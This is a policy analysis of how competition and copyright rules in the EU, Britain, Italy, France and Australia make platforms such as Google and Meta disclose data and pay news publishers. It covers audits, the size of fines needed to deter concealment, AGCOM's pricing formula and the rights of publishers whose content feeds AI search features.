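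If one side doesn't consent, however, the other gets only a daily average. Google's advertisers paid £8 and £5 in the two auctions, and the publisher received £6 and £7, so both averages are £6.50. An average can completely hide a program that moves money from one auction to another, so this fallback is weakest against the practice that led to the complaints.

Gatekeepers that sell advertising set up price reports for European customers, and in January 2024 Apple announced more than 50 new reports on app performance, which it offered to developers worldwide. It is much less clear who uses these reports. In its template for compliance reports, the Commission asks for evidence that each measure is effective, but the public summaries contain far more about the tools than about how many businesses have used them. Low use would also be hard to interpret, because an advertiser may ignore a price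 report if it trusts the price, finds the file too large to open, or would buy the advertising regardless.

Article 6(10) should arguably have given European publishers their AI click data well before December 2026. The Act counts businesses whose websites appear in a search engine's index as its business users, and clicks are data about how customers interact with those businesses. AI Overviews reached several EU countries in March 2025. Google could reply that Search Console's totals already included those clicks, and it might be right about the wording of the law. No public decision has settled the question.

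The Commission's enforcement has concerned duties other than the four in the table. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for restricting what app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers, and Meta €200 million over the choice it gave users about their personal data. The law firm Steptoe, writing in mid-2026, lists actions against Google under the Act over self-preference in search, app-store rules, the demotion of publishers' content, data sharing with rivals and Android. The Commission also fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for favouring its own advertising technology services, but under ordinary competition law.

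This doesn't prove that gatekeepers are complying with the four duties. A regulator with limited staff pursues the breaches that large complainants can document, and an advertiser that suspects a price is wrong would need the correct price to show it. The duties would apply to advertising in ChatGPT only if the Commission designated OpenAI as a gatekeeper for it.

### Britain's compliance scheme and the missing audit

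To check compliance, the CMA relies mainly on reports that Google writes about itself. It expected an implementation plan within a month of the June decision, covering Google's internal policies, how Google would monitor and enforce them, and who would be in charge. Google must then report every six months for the first year, and once a year after that if the CMA is generally satisfied. The CMA gets a confidential version of each report with detailed metrics, and expects to require Google to publish a summary.

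Each report has to explain how Google's controls and metrics work, give data on how many publishers use the controls and summarise what publishers have told Google. It must also show that Google has not bypassed an opt-out by getting the same content from another source. A named officer at Google has to answer the CMA's questions and report any problems without being asked, as soon as practicable.

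Cloudflare, the Financial Times, the Daily Mail's owner DMG Media and several trade bodies suggested an independent baseline audit at the start, followed by continuing outside scrutiny, which they argued would give publishers confidence in the scheme. Many of them also wanted separate crawlers, but the CMA answered that these would not have removed the need for checks, because Google could still pass pages from search to its AI systems internally.

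Google called the reporting burdensome and a third-party audit inefficient and disproportionate. It said the effort would divert money from innovation and investment in the UK, and that its internal processes and governance should be enough to demonstrate compliance.

The CMA requires Google to show that it complies, and considered an initial audit unnecessary given the implementation plan and regular reports. If it has concerns, the CMA can demand documents, open an investigation or commission a report from a "skilled person", meaning an independent expert. This avoids paying for an audit when Google is complying. The Digital Markets Act similarly requires gatekeepers to report on their own compliance every year, and the only routine independent audit covers their descriptions of how they profile consumers.

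The CMA needs a reason to be concerned before it sends in an expert, and Google produces most of the evidence that could give it one. Facebook's incorrect viewing figures would have looked fine in a compliance report, because the written definition was correct and the error was in the calculation. An expert sent in later can recalculate this month's clicks, but not last year's if Google has deleted the logs. If the CMA doesn't want a baseline audit, it could at least require Google to keep a random sample of raw records from the first day onward.

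An audit of click counts can also be small. If 1% of records are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain at least one wrong record about 95% of the time. The auditor has to draw the sample, because the audits of hidden tokens failed when the provider supplied the evidence. Auditors could also have volunteers click 1,000 links to a few cooperating sites and check how many of those clicks appear in the sites' reports. Once AI visits carry referral labels, publishers can compare the clicks Google reports with the visits they record themselves. The two will never match exactly, since some people close a page before it loads, but a sudden change in the ratio needs explaining.

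The CMA also plans to assess whether the rule is working. It will track how many publishers use the controls, how much traffic publishers get, how often AI answers contain links, and whether Google signs more deals to pay for content. Some of these measures are hard to interpret. If few publishers use the controls, they may be content with the AI features or may feel unable to opt out. The CMA would have to ask publishers to find out which, and it intends to gather evidence from them as well as from Google.

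### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a platform gains £50 million by hiding data, and the chance that anyone finds out is one in ten. If the fine is £300 million, the platform expects to pay £30 million on average, leaving it £20 million better off. The fine has to exceed £500 million to make hiding the data unprofitable. In general, the fine must be larger than the gain divided by the probability of detection, an argument that goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment. If the regulator also takes back the £50 million, the remaining penalty has to exceed £450 million.

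A fine has to be larger the later it comes. If it comes five years after the gain, and the company could have earned 10% a year on the money, a £500 million fine has to rise to about £805 million. Twelve years passed between the start of Project Bernanke and Judge Brinkema's ruling.

The fine needed to deter concealment falls as the chance of detection rises. An audit that raised that chance from one in ten to one in two would cut the necessary fine from £500 million to £100 million. If courts would not uphold a fine of more than twice the gain, the chance of detection has to be above one half. An audit therefore lets a regulator deter concealment with fines that a court is likely to accept, which is a stronger reason for having one than the confidence it gives publishers.

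The legal ceilings look ample.

| Law | Maximum for breaking the rule | Maximum for false or misleading information to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| UK digital markets law, behind the CMA's requirements | 10% of worldwide turnover, plus daily fines | 1% of worldwide turnover, plus daily fines |
| EU Digital Markets Act | 10%, or 20% for a repeated breach | 1% |
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% | 1% |
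| EU Platform-to-Business Regulation | Each member state decides | Each member state decides |

Italy's law on payments to press publishers caps fines at 1% of turnover for platforms that withhold the data needed to work out a fair price. Alphabet's turnover passed $400 billion in 2025, so a 10% fine would be over $40 billion and a 1% fine over $4 billion. Both are many times the amount in the example.

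Actual fines are much smaller than the statutory maximum. The April 2025 fines on Apple and Meta were each about 0.15% of the company's annual turnover, and the advertising technology fine on Google was about 1%. These may have been the right amounts, since regulators have to consider how serious a breach was and whether the rule was new. But a company deciding whether to correct an awkward figure will consider the fines it has seen and the chance of being caught, and give little weight to the maximum.

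Google may have to pay damages on top of a fine. According to Steptoe, a business that loses money because Google breaks a conduct requirement can sue in the High Court or the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which voluntary commitments would not have allowed. The business still has to show what it lost. A publisher that stayed in AI features because of an inflated click count would have to prove that it would otherwise have left and done better outside them, and for that it needs the estimate that Google doesn't publish. But a lawsuit can also uncover documents, as happened in the American cases, and that raises the chance of detection for everyone.

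Heavy fines can discourage a platform from reporting an honest mistake. Suppose a platform finds an error that would cost £20 million to correct and refund. If hiding it carries a one-in-ten risk of a £500 million fine, the expected cost of hiding it is £50 million, so the platform does better to report it. But if reporting it also brings the £500 million fine, the platform will keep quiet. A regulator should therefore treat an error that a platform promptly reports and corrects far more leniently than one it conceals. The regulator should also require the platform to tell the affected businesses directly, because a notice on a help page is easy to miss.

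### Signs that a disclosure rule is failing

A regulator or a trade body can watch for the following without access to the platform's logs.

- Corrections nearly always turn out to lower figures that had flattered the platform. Honest errors should go both ways, and ten in a row in the same direction would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.
- Outsiders find the errors. A platform whose internal checks work should be reporting some mistakes before its customers do.
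- The ratio between the platform's clicks and the labelled visits that sites record shifts suddenly across many sites, and the platform has announced no change in how it counts.
- The platform redefines a metric and doesn't recalculate the earlier months, so nobody can see a trend.
- Reports describe policies and tools at length but give few numbers, or the blacked-out passages grow from one report to the next.
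- Few businesses open the data, and those that do say it arrives after they have had to decide, or in a form they can't use.
- Complaints keep rising while the regulator opens no investigations and never commissions an independent check.
- Detailed figures give way to averages whenever the other side of a deal withholds consent, and the platform's standard terms make withholding it the default.

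## Joining disclosure to a right to refuse and an arbiter

Even a perfectly audited click count does little for a publisher that has to accept the platform's terms. Under the bargaining test described earlier, data changes a deal only if the business can make an offer, refuse, or go elsewhere. Italy, France and Australia have each tried to give news publishers some of that power, mainly through a third party who can name a price when talks fail. They designed their rules for search engines and social networks, not AI answers, but they have run into most of the problems that a rule for AI platforms would face.

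### How Italy works out a price

Italy's version is part of the copyright law that implements the EU's 2019 copyright directive. According to PPC Land (2026), a platform that uses press articles, or intends to, must negotiate with their publishers and must not make those publishers' content less visible in search results during the talks. It must also provide the data needed to calculate a payment within 30 days of a request or face a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. If the two sides can't agree on a sum within 30 days, either can go to AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, which then has 60 days to decide which side's offer fits its criteria or set a sum of its own.

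AGCOM starts with the advertising revenue the platform makes from using the publisher's articles. It subtracts what the publisher earns from readers the platform sends to its site, then multiplies the rest by a rate of up to 70%.

Suppose a platform makes €10 million a year from advertising around a newspaper's articles, and the newspaper makes €4 million from the visitors the platform sends it. The difference is €6 million, and the newspaper can get at most 70% of that, or €4.2 million. With the €4 million it already makes, its maximum total is €8.2 million.

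Suppose the platform then shows longer extracts, so fewer people click and the newspaper's income from visits drops to €1 million. The maximum payment rises to €6.3 million. The newspaper has lost €3 million in income from visits and gained €2.1 million in payment, so even at the top rate it recovers only 70 cents of each euro lost. If the newspaper earned more from the visits than the platform earned from the advertising, the platform would owe nothing.

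The publisher holds the second figure in the formula, its income from visits, and the platform can't check it. A newspaper that understates this income by €100,000 gains up to €70,000, so an auditor would need to examine both sides' books.

### Two years to price one publisher's news

GEDI, whose newspapers included *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, asked Meta for talks in June 2023 and applied to AGCOM that September. AGCOM set a price on 10 July 2025. Its decision, *Delibera n. 180/25/CONS* (2025), describes what happened in between.

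In April 2024 AGCOM asked Meta for its Italian revenue from each service, the share of posts that came from publishers, audience figures for GEDI and its main competitors, and details of Meta's contracts with other publishers. Meta challenged the request in court. Italy's highest administrative court suspended it in June, and a lower court annulled it in October. By then AGCOM had sent a narrower request. Meta replied but refused to share other publishers' figures, even anonymously, and challenged that request too. GEDI was also slow, taking more than nine months to report its income from visits, though part of that time fell in pauses that both companies had requested or a court had caused.

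GEDI had based its offer on guesswork. It took Meta's worldwide accounts, estimated Italy's share from the number of users, and assumed that 16% of the revenue came from news. That figure came from a 2019 study of clicks on Google, a different kind of service from Meta's. AGCOM found that neither GEDI's offer nor Meta's met its criteria, so it built an estimate from market research instead. The steps are shown below with invented numbers because AGCOM blacked out the real ones.

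| Step | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Facebook's advertising revenue in Italy | €1 billion |
| Multiply by the share of time on Facebook that people spend on news (5%) | €50 million |
| Multiply by the share of content that publishers posted themselves (60%) | €30 million |
| Multiply by GEDI's share of publishers' posts (20%) | €6 million |
| Subtract GEDI's income from visits (€1 million) | €5 million |
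| Multiply by the rate AGCOM set for GEDI (62%) | €3.1 million |

Each share stands in for something Meta could have counted. The fourth step, for example, counts a post that a million people read the same as one that nobody read. Errors also grow as the calculation proceeds. If the share of time spent on news were 4% instead of 5%, the payment would be about €2.4 million, nearly a quarter less, because the amount subtracted would stay the same.

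The 62% is the only number in the calculation that AGCOM published in full. It adds up points for six things.

| What AGCOM looked at | Points for GEDI |
|---|---|
| Readers on Facebook | 20 |
| Readers across the web | 17 |
| Number of journalists | 14 |
| Growth in spending on technology | 5 |
| Codes of conduct and fact-checking (6 for GEDI, less 3 for Meta's own efforts) | 3 |
| Age of its oldest newspaper | 3 |

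GEDI got full marks for age because it had owned the *Gazzetta di Mantova*, founded in 1664. Most of the other points are awarded for size. A small new website would therefore get a lower percentage of a smaller sum, whatever its articles were worth to the platform. That may be reasonable if the aim is to fund newsrooms, but that aim differs from correcting a price distorted by one side's lack of information.

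AGCOM also blacked out the final sum, so the next publisher to negotiate with Meta couldn't use it as a guide. In an earlier case, AGCOM's *Delibera n. 278/24/CONS* (2024) set Microsoft's payment to GEDI in July 2024, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Gedi vs Microsoft, Agcom sets fair compensation for online content* put the amount at $780,000 for two years of use in Bing.

Di Giorgi (2026), who works at AGCOM, explains in *Meta v. AGCOM* that AGCOM's figure isn't legally binding but serves as a benchmark for the talks. If the two sides still don't sign a contract, either can go to an ordinary court, so AGCOM is closer to an official valuer than to an arbitrator.

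### Figures that a platform will not or cannot supply

According to AGCOM's *Delibera n. 321/25/CONS* (2025), LinkedIn, the professional network that Microsoft owns, made no offer to GEDI. The company said it did not record advertising revenue by publisher and that extracting the information would be very burdensome. It also argued that publishers who post on LinkedIn accept terms giving it a broad, free licence.

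A company that sells advertising beside a mixed feed of job news, posts and articles may well not divide the revenue by source, and a duty to hand over data doesn't oblige it to have kept that data. A rule for AI answers could deal with this by naming the records a platform must keep, such as which pages each answer drew on and whether it carried advertising. AGCOM's method for Facebook also shows that a regulator can make an estimate from a few totals, so a platform can still be made to pay if it doesn't keep detailed accounts.

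The size of the fine also matters. In February 2026 AGCOM fined Meta under another law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation, for withholding information, after Meta had supplied little more than public company details. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 31/26/CONS* (2026) sets the fine at €103,291, the legal maximum, which Parliament had fixed in 1997 at 200 million lire. The 1% ceiling in the copyright law would be at least hundreds of millions of euros for a company of Meta's size, but it is no use until the courts have settled what the regulator may ask for. Italy could have avoided some of the delay by listing the required figures in the law itself.

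### What the EU's Court of Justice decided

Meta had challenged the whole system in 2023. It argued that the directive gives publishers a right to permit or forbid the use of their articles, not a right to be paid, and that Italy was restricting its freedom to run a business. *Should Facebook pay newspapers?*, a guide to the case by the Italian law firm Canella Camaiora, summarises the complaint as one about "a kind of news tax". The Italian court asked for guidance from the Court of Justice of the European Union, which replied on 12 May 2026.

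The court accepted the economic case for disclosure. It reasoned that only the platforms have the information needed to value the use of articles, such as the revenue they earn or expect from it, so publishers negotiate from a weaker position. The summary, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (2026), also explains that without the duty to keep content visible, a platform could put pressure on a publisher during the talks or conceal what its articles were worth. In the earlier example, a platform that showed the newspaper half as often might cut its own revenue from the articles to €5 million and the newspaper's income from visits to €2 million. The maximum payment would then fall by half, to €2.1 million.

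The judgment sets three conditions, according to PPC Land. Publishers must remain free to refuse permission or to give it for free. Platforms that neither use the articles nor intend to use them must not have to pay. The duties and fines must be proportionate. On proportionality, the court gave weight to an Italian provision that requires publishers to keep the platform's commercial data confidential.

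The court's first two conditions keep the payment a price rather than a tax and leave a platform free to stop using the articles. The court's remark that platforms have the data is less certain, because LinkedIn says it doesn't, at least in a usable form, and no court has tested that claim against LinkedIn's records.

The case then went back to the Lazio administrative court in Rome, which rejected Meta's challenge in October 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Editoria*. *Editoria* also quotes the president of the Italian newspaper publishers' federation calling for AGCOM's rules to take full effect. Meta could next appeal to the Council of State, which suspended AGCOM's first data request.

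Other EU countries may now copy the Italian system, but it covers only the press, so a gardening website gets nothing from it unless it counts as a press publication. AGCOM's published decisions on Meta and Microsoft concern posts and search results, so they don't settle whether a platform must pay when its AI summary restates an article's facts in new words.

### Google's promises in France

France relied on competition law. In 2020 its competition authority ordered Google to negotiate with news publishers in good faith, and in 2021 it fined Google €500 million for failing to do so. In June 2022 it accepted commitments from Google and made them binding. Google promised to make an offer within three months of a request, using transparent and objective criteria, and to give publishers the information they needed to assess it. It also promised that the talks would not affect how it ranked or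 displayed their content. An independent trustee would monitor Google's compliance, and publishers could go to arbitration if talks failed.

In March 2024 the authority fined Google another €250 million for breaking several of those promises. It found that Google had not given publishers the information properly, had not explained clearly how it calculated its offers, and had not cooperated fully with the trustee. It also found that Google had trained its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, on publishers' content without telling them or the authority. Until late September 2023 Google gave publishers no way to refuse this use without affecting how their articles appeared elsewhere on Google. Google agreed not to contest the facts but called the fine disproportionate.

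By March 2024, Google said it had agreements with 280 French publishers and was paying them tens of millions of euros a year. The two fines together were many times that annual amount, and the second came within two years of the commitments. Involving an outsider probably helped the authority find the breaches, since publishers who received incomplete data could not easily tell what was missing.

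### Australia's threat of arbitration

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code became law in early 2021. It let the government designate a platform, which would then have to tell publishers what data it collected about people reading their news, and give them two weeks' notice of changes likely to have a significant effect on their traffic. If bargaining and mediation failed, a panel would choose between the two sides' final offers. The panel could not split the difference, so each side had a reason not to exaggerate.

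Final-offer arbitration favours the side that can best predict what the panel will think fair. Suppose the panel thinks A$5 million is fair. The platform knows the figures and offers A$4 million. The publisher has only a rough estimate and asks for A$8 million. The panel picks the closer offer, so the publisher gets A$4 million. If the publisher had seen the same figures, it could have asked for A$5.5 million and won. The information duty and the arbitration therefore belong together, because without the duty the less informed party can lose through an honest mistake.

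Nobody has seen how this works in practice, because the government never designated a platform. Facebook removed news from its Australian service for about a week in February 2021, the government amended the bill, and Google and Facebook then made more than 30 voluntary deals. Rod Sims, who chaired the competition regulator at the time, put their value at over A$200 million a year. The information duties never applied, so Australian publishers obtained these payments without getting the data, while the government was ready to send the platforms to arbitration.

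The threat of arbitration works only while a platform wants to carry news. Meta began blocking news in Canada in August 2023 rather than pay under a law similar to Australia's, and in March 2024 it announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. The Australian government responded in December 2024 with a plan called the News Bargaining Incentive, a charge on large platforms that they could reduce by making deals with publishers. Platforms could not avoid the charge by dropping news. But charging platforms that carry no news brings the payment much closer to the tax that Meta complained of in Italy, where platforms that don't use news cannot be required to pay.

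### The platforms' case against paying

Platforms argue that publishers choose to post on social networks and let search engines list their pages because they want the readers, so the visits already compensate them. The Italian formula reflects part of this argument by subtracting the income from those visits. Maciej Szpunar, the adviser to the EU court in the Meta case, also accepted that small local publishers in particular may gain more from the extra readers than they lose when people read only the extract.

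The more serious argument is that news earns the platforms very little. In March 2025 Google published the results of an experiment in which it removed European news publishers' content from Search, News and Discover for 1% of users in eight EU countries. It reported that its advertising revenue did not measurably change and that usage fell by less than 1%.

The Italian calculation measures how much money the platform makes around the articles, while Google's experiment measured how much it would lose without them. The second figure matters in bargaining theory, since a platform that would lose nothing has no reason to pay. By that standard, the Italian formula pays publishers too much. The experiment may understate Google's loss, though. People who found no news on Google for a couple of months may have kept using it out of habit, and some might have left eventually. Advertisers don't bid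 much on news searches, but news may keep people coming back for searches that earn more ad revenue.

The results of Google's test of search without newspapers also don't carry over to AI answers. A search page without newspapers still has other links, whereas an AI answer about yesterday's election has few sources to draw on if no publisher allows its work to be used. Only Google could repeat the test for AI answers. A regulator considering payment to publishers might reasonably ask it to, with an outsider deciding the design beforehand.

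Opponents also say that payment rules favour large, established publishers. AGCOM's points system gives them some support.

### Opting out in Britain, and doubts in Brussels

The British rule gives publishers a right to refuse, but so far no arbiter. The rule is broader than the control Google introduced in August 2026 for its AI search features. According to the CMA, it covers the use of search content for grounding and training, including fine-tuning, and also applies to Google's AI products outside search. Google must not rank a site lower, or display it differently in ordinary results, because the site opted out. Google also must not get the pages by paying someone else to crawl them.

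The right to refuse has gaps. Google doesn't have to remove content it has already used to train its models, and it may still use open-source datasets that contain a publisher's pages. Publishers told the CMA that some of these datasets may not be legal. The CMA replied that such datasets are by nature open to anyone.

Google objected to letting publishers withhold individual pages, saying this would require constant recrawling and make the experience inconsistent for users. The CMA saw no evidence that more crawling was necessary. Google then said the control was feasible but would take nine months, which is the limit in the final rule, so publishers should have it by March 2027. Control over individual pages matters a good deal for bargaining. Suppose a newspaper would lose £50,000 a year in visits from AI answers by opting out entirely, and gain £20,000 from readers who come back to its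 site. It stays in, and Google knows that it will. But if its exclusive investigations account for only £5,000 of the loss and £15,000 of the gain, the newspaper can withdraw those pages alone and be £10,000 a year better off. Google would then lose the investigations from its AI answers unless it paid for them.

Google also warned that publishers might free-ride if they could refuse grounding and training separately. Publishers might allow grounding, which brings them visits, but refuse the training that makes the product possible. Outside search, the CMA left both uses under a single control, so a publisher that would charge different prices for them can't yet refuse one and sell the other.

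None of this helps publishers that can't afford to opt out, and some told the CMA they were in that position. So far, the CMA has said only that it may take further measures on payment. The 2024 law that gives the CMA its powers includes a final-offer procedure much like Australia's, but the CMA can use it only after a company has broken an order about payment terms, and it has not yet set any such terms for Google.

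The European Commission is also examining whether publishers can use the opt-out in practice. In December 2025 it opened a competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, reports that the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire in July 2026 asking whether they planned to opt out, what would make them do so, and what they thought of Google's decision in May to merge AI Overviews and AI Mode into one experience. A survey of intentions is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because publishers who want payment have a reason to say they can't leave.

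Five French trade bodies added a complaint on 29 October 2026, three months after Google launched its AI answers in France. They represent magazines, trade titles, independent news sites, online services and digital marketing firms. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) quotes their claim that Google uses their content "without any transparency or effective control being given to them". The trade bodies have not published the complaint, and their statement contains no traffic figures, so outsiders can't yet judge the evidence. The investigation could end in binding changes or in fines of up to 10% of Google's worldwide revenue. According to *Regno Unito indaga Meta su condizioni sfruttatrici per i media* (Euronews, 2026), Britain was investigating Meta too the day after the complaint, over its terms for media companies.

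### Presuming that content was used

A publisher can't claim payment if it can't show that a developer used its work. Use in training is the hardest to show because it leaves no log that the publisher can see. Some legislators therefore want to reverse the burden of proof. A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would presume that an AI developer had used a protected work if some sign connected with the system or its output made this plausible. The developer could rebut the presumption. Members of the European Parliament have called for a similar presumption against developers that fail to meet their transparency duties.

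A presumption of use gives the developer a reason to disclose without anyone having to specify which data. If it didn't use the work, it can end the claim by opening its records, but if it stays silent, the court treats it as having used the work. This is the unravelling argument, except that courts rather than publishers draw the conclusion from silence.

How well a presumption of use works depends largely on what triggers it. If a page's presence on the open web were enough, nearly every site owner could make a claim against nearly every developer. If answering each claim cost £2,000 in lawyers' and engineers' time, ten thousand claims would cost £20 million, which Google could absorb and a start-up could not. Server logs showing that the developer's crawler had fetched the page, or an output that repeats a distinctive passage, would be a fairer trigger. Even then, the developer may struggle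 to prove that it didn't use the work, because the same article may have reached it through another site or a purchased dataset. A presumption also establishes only that there was some use, not how much the work contributed, so someone still has to set a price.

### Bargaining as a group

Publishers can also gain strength by bargaining together. Australia's competition regulator let Country Press Australia, which represents local newspapers, bargain jointly, and the group reached deals with both Google and Facebook. In Italy, GMDE's *Fair remuneration for online publishing* reports that AGCOM has received just over 20 applications and that publishers are increasingly applying in groups, which makes the procedure easier for smaller ones to use. A group also pays much the same for lawyers and experts as a single publisher would. The European Publishers Council's *EPC Welcomes Landmark CJEU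 Ruling Protecting Publishers' Rights Against Tech Giants* (2026) emphasizes transparency, but even complete data hardly helps a small publisher that bargains alone.

A group that relies on threatening to withdraw tends to break up. Suppose the 40 gardening sites in the earlier example, together worth £400,000 a year, demand £200,000, or £5,000 each. The platform can offer one of them £20,000 to stay. That site would gain by accepting. With one good source left, the platform's answers might be almost as good as before, and the other 39 sites would have given up their visits for nothing. To prevent this, the group needs a contract that binds its members, which a competition authority may reject for fear that the group would overcharge.

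With an arbiter, the group does not need a boycott, which the platform could break. It presents its claim and the arbiter sets a fee. The arbiter can also refuse an excessive claim, which answers much of the objection about overcharging. Collective claims and arbitration therefore work better together than either does alone, particularly for publishers too small to put pressure on a platform.

### The schemes under the bargaining test

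| Scheme | Data that publishers get | Who can name a price | Power to refuse | Payments so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | What is needed to calculate the fee, though the platforms have resisted | AGCOM, as a benchmark | Yes, with visibility in search protected during talks | A reported $780,000 from Microsoft for two years. AGCOM keeps Meta's sum secret |
| France | What is needed to assess Google's offer, though Google broke the promise | Arbitrators, if talks fail | Yes, and talks must not affect ranking | Tens of millions of euros a year from Google |
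| Australia | None, because the government designated no platform | A panel, also only after designation | Little, and the platform could drop news | Over A$200 million a year at first, before Meta withdrew |
| Britain | Impressions, clicks and click-through rates in AI features | Nobody yet | Yes, for AI features only | None required |

None of the four schemes makes it easier for publishers to go elsewhere, so all four depend on offers and refusals. The British scheme passes the test only for publishers that could afford to leave, though it will pass for more publishers once the page controls arrive. The Italian and French schemes pass even for publishers that couldn't leave, because a third party can name a price. Australia's results suggest that the prospect of arbitration can raise payments even when publishers have no data.

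The data can help an arbiter set the price. In the gardening guides example, licensing cost the publisher 10 and the guides were worth either 100 or 20 to the platform. Suppose an arbiter who can see the value divides the gain equally. The award is then 55 if the guides are worth 100 and 15 if they are worth 20.

If one set of guides in ten is worth 100, an arbiter who can see each set's value awards 19 on average. An arbiter who knows only the odds also awards 19, halfway between the cost of 10 and the average value of 28. Publishers as a group therefore lose nothing when the arbiter can't see the value, but the publisher of the best guides gets 19 instead of 55, and the rest get a little too much.

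If half the guides are worth 100, an arbiter who knows only those odds awards 35. The platform pays that for the valuable guides and stops using the others, as the EU court's conditions allow. After costs, a publisher makes 12.5 on average, compared with 25 under an arbiter who can see the figures. The arbiter needs the data more than the publisher does, but in Italy the courts struck down the first request for it.
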